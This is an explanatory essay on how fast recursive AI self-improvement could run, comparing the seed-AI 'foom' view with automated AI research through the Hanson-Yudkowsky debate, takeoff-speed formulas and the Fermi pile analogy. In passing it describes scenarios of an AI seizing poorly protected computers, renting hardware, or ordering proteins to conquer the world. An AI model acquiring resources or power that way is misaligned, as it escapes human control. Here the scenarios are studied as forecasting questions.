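# How fast AI could improve itself: seed AI compared with automated AI research

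## Two accounts of AI improving AI, and how their speed is measured

Recursive self-improvement is any loop in which AI helps to make better AI, which then helps more. Researchers and forecasters have disagreed for decades about how fast such a loop could run. Writers in the 1990s and 2000s mostly imagined a single program that rewrote its own code, and they expected it to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in hours, days or weeks. In the models and scenarios of the 2020s, many AI systems do the work of a research laboratory, and estimates are usually months to years. The two groups disagree about some facts, such as how long it takes to produce a new AI model, and they model the process of improvement differently. They also measure the time between different events, so two authors can publish very different figures while expecting much the same future.

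The idea predates both camps. Alan Turing thought in 1951 that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", a line quoted in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computers, gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

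The argument also requires the process to repeat. As the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the second machine must build a third, the third a fourth, and each must be better at AI research than the one before. Whether this continues depends on how much better each machine can make the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's condition that, among systems of a certain class, a given increase in intelligence must yield an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Yudkowsky treats the size of that second increase as the open question.

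None of this specifies how long the improvement would take. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, a prediction Vernor Vinge later quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. But that prediction covers only when the first such machine would arrive, not how quickly it would then pull ahead. Chalmers's condition could hold whether the loop takes an hour or a decade.

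### The two loops

Good (1962) remarked that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and that people could get around this by letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

A seed AI takes this route. It is designed to understand and rewrite its own program, so that each version builds a better one. For example, a program might read its own source code, find a clumsy routine, write a better one, check that it works and restart as the new version. None of these steps requires new chips or buildings. If the cycle is quick and the gains continue, the result could be foom, or hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from modest ability to far above human ability too fast for outsiders to respond. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued over that prospect in late 2008.

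In the newer account, automated AI research, AI systems do the research and engineering that an AI company's human staff do now. "Full automation" means that they do all of it. Each cycle of improvement has more stages than in the seed AI account. Copies of the current model propose changes to the algorithms or the training data, write the code, and test the changes in experiments. The changes that work go into a training run, the long computation that produces the next model. Once the new model has been tested, it takes over the research.

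Researchers have names for several quantities that can slow this loop. Serial speed is how fast one AI worker thinks, and parallel copies are the workers that run at once. Experiment compute is the computing power the company uses to test research ideas, not to train the final model or run the AI workers. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so an algorithm that needs half the computation for the same result doubles effective compute on the same chips. A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration in AI progress that comes from better algorithms, data and methods while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. This version of the company story is the closest to the seed AI, since neither depends on making more chips.

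The company version also has a precedent. Robin Hanson, an economist, opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary firm called UberTool, which would use its tools to improve its tools and keep the results in-house until its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. As a challenge, he asked what could convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. He also observed that a set of tools improves especially quickly when the tools help improve one another in short cycles and the help is strong. The length of the cycles and the strength of the help are separate conditions, and much of the confusion about speed comes from treating them as one.

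Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for both loops, whether an AI edits its own files or builds an entirely new system. He includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out, so the term doesn't imply any particular pace. By this broad definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening. Ord's examples include AI that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and AI that helps write the code of new AI systems.

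### What "how long" can mean

The most common measure of speed is the time AI takes to get from one named level of ability to another. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) asks how long it would take to get from a human-level general machine intelligence to a radically superintelligent one. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, he classes a takeoff as slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

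Writers define these labels differently. In an essay on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. A nine-month transition is therefore "moderate" for Bostrom and "fast" for them, while a six-week one falls into a gap between Bostrom's classes. The endpoint varies too. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would end the takeoff either when AI far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas or when it does almost all economically productive work, and those events could be years apart. The starting point also varies. An author who starts timing when AI can do all of a programmer's work will get a longer interval than one who waits until AI can do everything a human researcher does, even if both expect the same events on the same dates.

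Bostrom also wrote down a ratio for the speed itself:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to grow, at first because human-level AI would attract interest and investment, and later because the system would pass what he called the crossover, after which its improvement would come mainly from its own work. He thought recalcitrance might well fall, since a capable AI could quickly read the whole internet, or far more hardware could be bought to run it. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not rule out a slow one.

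The ratio is true by definition, so any forecast made with it depends on the values put into it. *Superintelligence 6* identifies the most controversial assumption as the claim that a high ratio before crossover will bring either explosive growth or an early crossover. Effort rises on many projects without any of them coming to contribute as much to its own progress as the rest of the world does. A comment under the guide adds that developers would probably have used up the easy gains from hardware and reading on the way to human level. This objection has held up for reading, at least, since language models took in much of the internet while they were still well short of human researchers. More recent growth models represent the same trade-off with the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Under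 full automation, progress accelerates when r is above 1.

Other authors report a doubling time, which is how long a chosen measure of progress takes to double. The result depends heavily on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on Elo, the standard rating scale for players. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, and Ord notes that the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Another possible measure is world output. Yudkowsky cites a forecast by Hanson in which world output doubles in somewhere between a month and a year once AI labour is cheap. This forecast is compatible with a claim that one program's ability doubles in a day, because its ability could keep doubling at that rate for some time before the effect showed up in world output.

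Some forecasters define a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. In a written discussion of that test, Yudkowsky objected that he expects growth to stay at 5 percent a year until everybody dies within seconds, without ever passing through 3,000 percent a year. In that scenario, output statistics would be a poor measure of how fast AI took off.

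Another measure of speed is the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI progresses with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. A speed-up of ten means ten years of ordinary progress in one year. Predicting when superintelligence will arrive also requires an estimate of how much more progress is needed, so forecasters who agree on the speed-up can still disagree widely about the takeoff. With a steady tenfold speed-up, superintelligence would take six months to reach if it is five years of ordinary progress beyond today's best systems, but five years if it is fifty years beyond them.

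### Generation time, and a nuclear pile

The last measure is generation time, which is how long one pass round the loop takes, from an AI starting work on an improvement to the improved AI starting work. Ord borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Doubling time is different because it also depends on how much each pass improves the AI. For example, a loop that doubles ability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds, but each pass takes twice as long in the second loop.

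Suppose that each pass doubles some measure of ability, and that superintelligence needs ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase. If a pass lasts three months, as would fit the forecasts of the 2020s, reaching superintelligence takes 30 months. If a pass lasts a day, as would suit a seed AI, it takes ten days. Both cases assume the same number of improvements of the same size, and differ only in how long each pass takes.

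For gains other than a doubling there is a short formula. Let k be the factor by which the measure grows in one pass and T the generation time. After n passes the measure has grown by k multiplied by itself n times, which reaches 2 when n equals ln 2 / ln k. So

doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln k

When each round of improvement brings only a small gain, a large speedup takes many rounds. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search 10 percent faster. If its staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Doubling the staff's speed would take nearly 1,400 such rounds, which is more than a century at one round a month or just under a day at one round a minute.

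Yudkowsky gives a physical example with almost the same k in his 2008 blog post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* and again in the 2013 report. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and k is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, the intensity had by then risen 16,000-fold, which is consistent with 14 doublings.

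Yudkowsky does not state the generation times, but they can be calculated from the formula. With k at 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,156 generations, so a doubling time of two minutes means that each generation lasted roughly a tenth of a second. That is long for a neutron, because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons in the pile came late, from the decay of fission products, and raised the average. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky writes that if the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. This implies a generation of about 0.0001 seconds, which gives a doubling time of 0.12 seconds. His figure may be too short, since a neutron in a typical reactor core lasts closer to a thousandth of a second, which would make the doubling time a little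 over one second. Even then, the same k would give growth a hundred times faster than what Fermi observed.

Yudkowsky applies the nuclear vocabulary to AI. He calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains on short timescales, by rewriting its software or acquiring existing hardware, because it doesn't have to build new chip factories first. The factories correspond to the delayed neutrons. He describes the explosive case as "prompt k" much greater than one. This combines the claim that each pass of self-improvement yields large gains with the claim that each pass is short, and the two need separate evidence. Someone could accept the first claim and still expect the process to take years if each pass has to include a long training run.

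The comparison is inexact, as Yudkowsky said from the start. Neutrons do the same thing every generation, but nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, so each pass needs a new idea. In the pile, k depended on the bricks and the control rods, not on the number of neutrons. An AI that improves itself may raise or lower both k and T for the next pass, so the formula holds only while they stay constant. An AI developer also has more than one T. Ord's examples of loops range from seconds for redesigning the software scaffold around a fixed model, to months for better pretraining (the main stage of a training run), to decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines.

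## Why early writers expected a seed AI to improve itself within hours or weeks

A seed AI could improve quickly because each round of self-improvement takes only as long as the AI needs to think of a change and test it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did the most to develop the idea, described the process in much the same way from the late 1990s to 2013. Each time the AI rewrites part of its code and restarts, it becomes a slightly better programmer, so it finds improvements that the previous version missed.

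The AI would need a lot of human help to reach that stage. In a September 1998 email titled *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky expected a "long period while we add more computers and fiddle continuously with the code". Ten years later he thought the real takeoff would begin once the AI could do AI theory, which meant rewriting the field's standard textbook as well as its own program. In his 2013 report, he guessed that the threshold lay well above a program that only makes other programs run faster, and well below many sped-up copies of John von Neumann, the mathematician he used as his standard of genius. In each version the fast phase starts when the AI can keep improving without people, so the hours or weeks don't include the years people spend getting it there.

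The loop also has no training run in it. The program that trains a modern language model is fairly short, and the model's abilities lie in billions of numbers learned from huge amounts of data. If the model rewrote its training program, it would be no smarter until somebody ran the new program, which can take weeks or months. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts raised this objection at the time, suspecting that the code of a real AI would be small and already well optimised, and that the mind itself would be a vast set of coefficients produced by learning. Such an AI might build a better successor, but the "self" part of self-improvement might not work. Another reader answered that building a new AI and improving oneself are pretty much the same. The result may be the same, but training a successor takes far longer than the seconds needed to rewrite a file.

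### How long Yudkowsky said it would take

In the 1998 email, Yudkowsky predicted the shape of a seed AI's improvement curve, which included a sudden jump, but gave no duration. He allowed that the AI might be slow enough for people to watch the jump "in slow motion".

The best-known figure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post "What I Think, If Not Why", published on 11 December 2008, which defined a fast takeoff as one that takes weeks or hours rather than years or decades. In another post from the same debate, he contrasted human ancestors' brains, which grew about fivefold in five million years, with an AI that spreads onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. The five minutes cover only the spread to new hardware, not the whole takeoff.

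In 2013 Yudkowsky gave a much wider range, writing that the time between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence "might be months or years, or days or seconds". He included seconds because a processor carries out billions of steps in a second, while a neuron needs at least a millisecond to recover after firing. He thought some AI designs might need centuries, but considered them irrelevant because a faster project would start later and overtake them. This is a reasonable argument for looking at the fastest workable design, but it doesn't show how fast that design would be.

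Other writers continued to use "hard takeoff" to mean a very fast transition. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) defines it as a transition from human level to superintelligence in "minutes, hours or days", which excludes the weeks that Yudkowsky had allowed in 2008.

Yudkowsky didn't calculate any of his figures. He wrote in 2008 that he didn't think anyone could predict the course of a hard takeoff mathematically, because real progress would include sudden jumps and obstacles that the feedback would amplify. He said he would stick to the qualitative prediction, "AI go FOOM". A reader replied that without quantitative predictions, nobody could say that the process might take an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky thought he could rule out the middle of the range without predicting a particular value. He based this on the speed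 of computers, the amount of hardware an AI could obtain, and the way feedback behaves.

### Fast thinking and spare computers

Neurons fire between 2 and 200 times a second, and nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky concluded from such figures that physics would allow a mind to think a million times faster than a human, as long as it didn't have to wait for the outside world. It would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and the roughly 2,400 years of thinking from Socrates's birth to Turing's death in about 21 hours. He asked whether anyone would still expect a society of such minds to take a year and a half to produce its next generation of computers.

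This argument is about what is physically possible, and the first capable AI could be far slower. Yudkowsky discussed two possible reasons. The AI might already use a large share of the world's computing power, which would make it hard to speed up, or it might think quickly but have to wait for experiments. He suggested a rough test for which fields have the second problem. Most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, which means that researchers' thinking must be the scarce resource. Astronomers, in contrast, schedule every minute of telescope time. By this test, much current AI research resembles astronomy, since AI companies run their computing clusters all night.

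Yudkowsky accepted that slow instruments could limit a fast mind, but he thought it would act like a civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection and look for the quickest route to better tools. His usual example was an AI that learns to predict how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses them to build molecular machines. In a footnote, he imagined such an AI complaining that its four-day conquest of the world had involved a wait of twenty thousand subjective years. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 partly achieved the first step by accurately predicting the structures of many proteins, but molecular machines of the kind he described did not follow. However, AlphaFold is a specialised program, and he was describing a general intelligence that could also plan the later steps.

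Spare hardware could help even an AI that thinks slowly. In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it already had in mind. The AI might then take over poorly protected computers across the internet, or earn enough money to rent more. He supposed that 10,000 times the computing power might make it only ten times as fast at improving itself, which would cut the fifty years to five. Cutting that to weeks would require the gains to compound. Yudkowsky expected that they would, because every later improvement to the AI's code would run on 10,000 times as much hardware.

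Yudkowsky expected the AI to rewrite its own code first and build chip factories only when it had run out of quicker improvements. He compared an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. Reinvesting at the hourly rate for a year would yield more than 6,000 times the original stake. The comparison explains why a rational AI would prefer short cycles, but it doesn't establish that the AI could keep finding 0.1 percent improvements every hour for a year. Yudkowsky acknowledged that changes to the code would hit a ceiling at some point.

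The amount of spare hardware also depends on who builds the AI. Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter more than computing power, but he couldn't rule out that a large organisation would run its AI on huge amounts of hardware from the start. The leading AI companies have done this, so their systems have less room to expand than an AI on a thousand processors would have had in 2008. Yudkowsky warned that an AI that starts with a lot of hardware might not be any safer, since if its algorithms are wasteful, improving them would produce a larger gain.

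### Fizzle or runaway

In the 1998 email, Yudkowsky had already given a reason to doubt that a fast-thinking AI with plenty of hardware would improve gradually. He argued that each increase in intelligence either makes the AI efficient enough to find the next increase or fails to. In the first case the AI surges ahead until it meets an obstacle, and in the second it stops. He therefore predicted "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow progress only where humans intervened or added computing power.

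A process that stops is easy to construct. In an example from the 2013 report, an AI that puts in work w gets back only the natural logarithm of w. If w is 1,000, the return is 6.908. Adding this to the original work and trying again gives 6.915, and further rounds barely increase the return. Similarly, a compiler that optimises its own code becomes faster once, but the faster version cannot improve the code further.

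But a feedback loop can also continue indefinitely without becoming fast enough to call an explosion. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky gives the example of an investor who has $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the interest. The investment grows by 4 percent a year, doubling about every 17 years.

How likely is an AI to end up with this kind of steady growth? The answer depends on the generation time. Suppose that a slow rise means ability doubling every one to ten years. The formula for doubling time in the previous section then gives the values of k, the factor by which ability grows in one pass, that would produce such a rise:

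| Length of one pass | k if ability doubles every ten years | k if ability doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1.000008 | 1.00008 |
| One day | 1.0002 | 1.002 |
| Three months | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| One year | 1.07 | 2 |

If each pass takes a day, an AI that gains even 1 percent per pass improves too fast to count as a slow rise. With three-month passes, any gain from 2 to 19 percent per pass would count, a range about a hundred times as wide as the one for one-day passes. Yudkowsky's claim that a slow rise requires improbably exact returns is therefore plausible for a program that edits itself every day, but much weaker for AI systems that must finish a long training run before they can use their improvements.

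Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole". He argued that people regard years as a natural pace because they have experienced nothing else, much as they might regard Earth's temperature as normal although most of the universe is far too hot or far too cold for life. In 2013 he added that an AI that was improving slowly wouldn't stay slow, because each improvement would move it closer to runaway self-improvement. He also argued from evolution that further gains in intelligence need not become drastically harder near the human level, since it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

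One reader objected that the growth rate in his equation could take any value, so there was no clear boundary between fast and slow, and asked why he didn't try to estimate it. Another observed that humans would do all the work at first, possibly for many years, so the AI would initially improve on a human timescale. The second objection seems stronger to me because it means the initial rate isn't a random draw from every possible rate.

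Suppose, for example, that ability is doubling once a year when AI takes over the research. If every doubling takes the same time, a thousandfold gain takes ten years. If each doubling takes 10 percent longer than the one before, it takes about 16 years. If each takes 10 percent less time, it takes about six and a half. In that last case the doubling times add up to a finite total, which makes the growth a runaway in the mathematical sense, but the thousandfold gain still takes years. A takeoff that starts at this pace could finish within weeks only if the doubling time shrank drastically almost at once.

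Progress since 2008 also doesn't fit well with the idea that self-improvement must either fizzle out or run away. AI systems have contributed to AI research for several years, and they have kept getting better without a runaway acceleration. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about minds that improve themselves without outside help, and people are still involved in AI research. The pace could change sharply when they no longer are.

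### Computers that design faster computers

An older argument yields a definite figure for how long runaway self-improvement would last. Ord traces the argument's central step to equations that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published in 1985 and that the roboticist Hans Moravec reused from 1999 onward. Both considered what would happen to Moore's Law, the trend for chips to double in power every couple of years, if AI improved the chips it ran on.

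Suppose that AI researchers who think at human speed need two years to double the speed of computers. They move onto the new computers and now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year. The doubling after that takes half a year. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

If each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before, a first doubling of two years leads in theory to infinite speed after four years. Yudkowsky starts with a doubling time of 18 months, so the next doublings take 9 months, then 4.5 months, and so on, with an end point at 36 months.

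The series assumes that the researchers change computers only when speed has fully doubled. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky also writes the process as an equation in which they speed up continuously. Let y be the amount of research time the AI workers have experienced, t calendar time, and D the research time needed for one doubling. Then

dy/dt = 2^(y/D)

and y becomes infinite at t = D / ln 2, or about 1.44 D. This is 26 months when D is 18 months, and a little under three years when D is two years.

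Most of this time passes during the first few doublings. In the 36-month version, the AI researchers reach about a thousand times human speed after ten doublings, with only one day left. An author could report the same curve as a three-year takeoff by starting the clock at human speed, or as a one-day takeoff by starting it when the AI is a thousand times faster. The model therefore does not support a jump from human level to superintelligence in hours or weeks. Yudkowsky's short durations depended on software improvements.

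The loop works this way only if computer speed is what limits the researchers. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers in 2008 had received computers from 2018, their next doubling would have taken perhaps 17 months instead of 18. If the engineers were software running on the chips, computers six doublings ahead would make them 64 times faster. A problem that takes ten years of research would then delay them by less than two months.

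But he got this result only by assuming that robots, instruments, factories and customers all speed up too. He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and meant it only as an illustration of strong feedback. Ord has since shown that such growth also requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer thought Moore's Law would play much of a role in an intelligence explosion. He expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips.

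### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson had been pressing Yudkowsky on these points since at least 1998. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes in his email, Hanson argued that people had long been improving their own intelligence, and that their progress hadn't looked like a runaway process. They made the easiest improvements first, so the later ones were harder, which offset the advantage of being smarter by then. The whole economy improved together, rather than one creature improving itself. Large, easy gains were rare, so most growth came from many small ones. Hanson asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long stream of large gains when nothing else had.

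Yudkowsky replied that the comparison was with the wrong kind of process. Evolution had shaped human brains, and humans had improved their tools and institutions, but nobody had redesigned the brain doing the improving. A seed AI would redesign itself. He agreed with Hanson about human genetic evolution over the past 50,000 years, but argued that over longer periods it showed long stretches of stability interrupted by sudden leaps. The history of AI, he said, also consisted of a few large successes among many failures. He saw no reason to expect a process with feedback to be smooth if processes without feedback already moved in jumps.

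Ten years later, in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson used the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a test case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, video conferencing and email. Hanson thought these conditions were close to ideal for a takeoff, since Engelbart had a powerful new technology, a tight loop of improvement and a long head start. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, the team broke up, and its tools don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much. He thought effective tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

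Yudkowsky answered in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion* that Engelbart was "not recursive enough". Engelbart's inventions sped up his engineering a little, but not enough to produce further inventions that would speed it up again. He was like someone who buys a few low-interest bonds and can't buy many more with the proceeds. Yudkowsky put Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that modified its own rules for making discoveries, in the same class.

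This explains why Engelbart's team didn't take off, but it makes Yudkowsky's position harder to test. If the feedback was too weak in every past case, those cases can't show whether a seed AI would succeed or fail. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky seemed to treat recursion as something a process either has or lacks, in which case nobody could have too little of it. He also called the model of researchers running on their own chips "extremely stark", because it left out factors that appear in even the simplest standard models of growth. Yudkowsky replied that adding recursion doesn't guarantee acceleration, and that most AIs would stall. They still disagreed about how strong the feedback would be in the first AI that could redesign itself, and neither had a measurement of it.

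### Hanson's forecast and the question of one project

Hanson expected very fast growth too. He described economic history as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the one before. In his account, the human population doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering. The economy doubled about every 900 years after farming spread, and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. The first transition sped growth up nearly 300-fold and the second 60-fold. Another transition of similar size would cut the present doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Yudkowsky attributes a somewhat more cautious forecast to him, a doubling time between a month and a year. Hanson had reached a similar figure in a separate model, in which computers run copies of human minds as cheap workers and the economy doubles in a matter of months.

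At one doubling a month, world output would grow a thousandfold in ten months. Governments would find this extremely hard to manage, even though it is slow compared with a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's forecast was too precise. It relied on only a few past transitions, and Yudkowsky thought AI might differ from all of them more than they differed from one another. Yudkowsky's own 2013 range, from seconds to years, avoids false precision but is so wide that it is of little use for planning.

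The larger disagreement was about whether one project would get far ahead of all the others. Hanson pictured many AI systems trading improvements across a world economy, each contributing only a small part of the total. Yudkowsky usually pictured one AI that makes most of its own improvements and doesn't share them. This difference affects speed as well as the outcome, because an economy can grow only as fast as its factories, suppliers and customers allow, while an isolated AI that can improve its own code depends on little outside its own hardware.

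In 2008 Hanson listed conditions that affect how dominant the winner of a technological race becomes. A lead grows when earlier success helps with later success and when design depends on a few crucial choices, but shrinks when rivals can copy one another, when they share standards and when they need one another's products. He noted that the first form of life seems to have eliminated every competitor, while the winners from farming and industry were much less dominant. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily.

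Yudkowsky accepted that leaks of knowledge could close a gap. He used them to explain why China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at 3, since China could import knowledge that others had already produced. But human ancestors had pulled away from chimpanzees because their genetic improvements did not spread between species. Similarly, an AI's changes to its own unusual code might be of no use to its rivals. And if progress became fast enough, even a seven-day lead could be decisive, because the leader could become superintelligent in that time.

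Yudkowsky moved some way towards Hanson's view, granting that a takeoff spread across many projects was "not completely unthinkable". Hanson's argument that AI designs would become more alike helped persuade him, as did the fact that chess programs had improved faster once their developers began to share code. Today a few companies lead the AI industry and keep many of their methods secret, as Yudkowsky expected of a local takeoff. But their models have similar designs, as Hanson had argued they would, and researchers who change employers take what they know with them. Competitors can therefore copy many small improvements fairly easily, though a single large discovery kept secret would be harder to match.

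## Whether progress waits on a few large insights

If one idea can make an AI far better, and the AI can check it quickly, the AI can improve itself about as fast as it can think. If the same gain requires thousands of small findings, each with its own experiment, the time needed for those experiments limits the pace, even when AIs do all the research.

Suppose an AI needs to become ten times as efficient and takes a day to test each idea. If one idea gives the whole gain, this takes a day. If each idea gives 10 percent, the AI needs about 25 of them. If each gives 1 percent, it needs more than 230, which takes over seven months. The AI could run many tests at once, but small improvements often overlap, so it would still have to check how they work together. A large idea can also be slow if the only convincing test is a long training run. The speed of progress therefore depends on how concentrated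 the gains are and how much testing they need.

### Chimpanzees, humans and accumulated knowledge

Yudkowsky's main evidence for concentrated gains comes from human evolution. The human and chimpanzee lines separated some five to seven million years ago, and the two species' brains still have much the same anatomy. Humans have about three times as much brain as a typical primate of their size, and about six times as much prefrontal cortex. Only humans build nuclear plants and spacecraft, though natural selection never acted on either skill. Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small change to an existing design can bring ability in many fields at once.

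He expected a similar jump once an AI could do AI theory, but in 2008 he said the evolutionary record only lightly suggested such a threshold. Many adaptations can build up in five million years, so the change could have been a long cascade of them. He also considered that the decisive change might have been in motivation, such as greater curiosity. AI developers could supply that from the start, and then no late jump would follow.

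In the 2008 debate, Hanson answered that a mind's abilities depend mostly on what it knows, and only a little on its basic design. Humans had essentially modern brains for many tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed. The later change was in the stock of tools, words and methods that people could copy from one another. If AI is similar, a program with a brilliant new architecture would still have to acquire a huge amount of detailed knowledge, which no single insight could supply.

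Hanson's favourite example was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge in a form that computers could use. Hanson thought Lenat was right about how much an AI needs to know. Yudkowsky thought Cyc had no real intelligence that could use the knowledge, and wrote that he wouldn't fear it even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

Large language models have since given some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Their training programs are general, as Yudkowsky would have expected, and nobody writes their knowledge in by hand as Lenat's staff did. But the models get most of their ability from a vast amount of human writing, which is accumulated content in Hanson's sense. An AI that learns this content by reading doesn't have to spend centuries building it up, but it may still have to produce new knowledge slowly.

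### Would a slightly worse version come first?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for gradual progress in a 2018 essay and debated it with Yudkowsky in 2021. In Scott Alexander's summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argues that whenever somebody can build an impressive machine, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful one a little earlier. So AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Christiano accepts that self-improvement could eventually lead to runaway growth, but he expects the world to notice the earlier stages. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

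Christiano's argument rests partly on competition for money. If a company can raise a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, a rival could have spent half as much six months earlier to train one that would only transform the economy, and made enormous profits in those six months. He therefore expects developers to find and sell these intermediate systems.

He set the chimpanzees aside because evolution did not select them for science, technology or the accumulation of culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for a long time. By contrast, AI companies are always looking for useful abilities, and they will usually make a trivial change if it would make a product ten times better. Alexander compares the chimpanzee to a company that designs excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales jump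 when it sets one up, but few companies make that mistake.

Yudkowsky agreed that precursors exist but disputed how long they last and how much they can do. He pointed out that a nuclear pile that almost sustained a chain reaction existed only an hour before the one that did. A system with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs may have far less than 95 percent of the finished system's effect. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, used mostly familiar techniques and still broke the trend in playing strength. Yudkowsky also knew of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that had most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

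He turned the point about mediocre self-improvement around in the same way. Humans took perhaps 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to being barely able to build AI, which is almost no time by evolutionary standards. The equivalent for AI might be a month, or even an hour. Alexander's own conversion, which he calls very forced, equates 500 million years of animal evolution with the history of AI research since 1955. On that scale, the seven million years between chimpanzee-like ancestors and humans correspond to about one year.

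So both men could be right that a weaker version comes first, but that wouldn't settle how long it takes for the stronger one to follow. AI products since their exchange look more like Christiano's picture, because companies have sold a long series of language models, each somewhat better than the last. This is useful evidence about how this kind of AI develops, but it can't rule out a threshold that no model has yet reached. Christiano's argument about incentives does give some reason to expect many developers to approach such a threshold at about the same time.

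By 2025 Yudkowsky's case relied less on speed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that the outcome of building superintelligence is easier to predict than the route or the timing, and they do not commit to a takeoff in hours or weeks. They estimate that computers could run human-quality thought at least 10,000 times as fast as a brain. Yudkowsky's 2013 figure was a hundred times higher. In the book's illustrative story, the AI delays making itself smarter because it can't be sure that a smarter version would keep its goals. Critics reply that speed still matters to the book's conclusion, since a slow takeoff could give developers more than one chance to correct a dangerous system.

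### Where the gains in language models came from

Unlike evolution or the history of cryptocurrency, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives evidence about how AI itself improves. It compares published models to estimate how much algorithms have progressed. By its estimate, a 2023 model needed about 22,000 times less computation than a 2012 model to perform equally well. Efficiency doubled about every eight months, which makes progress look like a steady stream of findings.

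Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which ideas had produced the gain. They replaced the modern components of a small transformer, the neural network design behind almost all current language models, with older ones and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same score. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together, including the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one item at a time, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate effects gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements overlapped a good deal.

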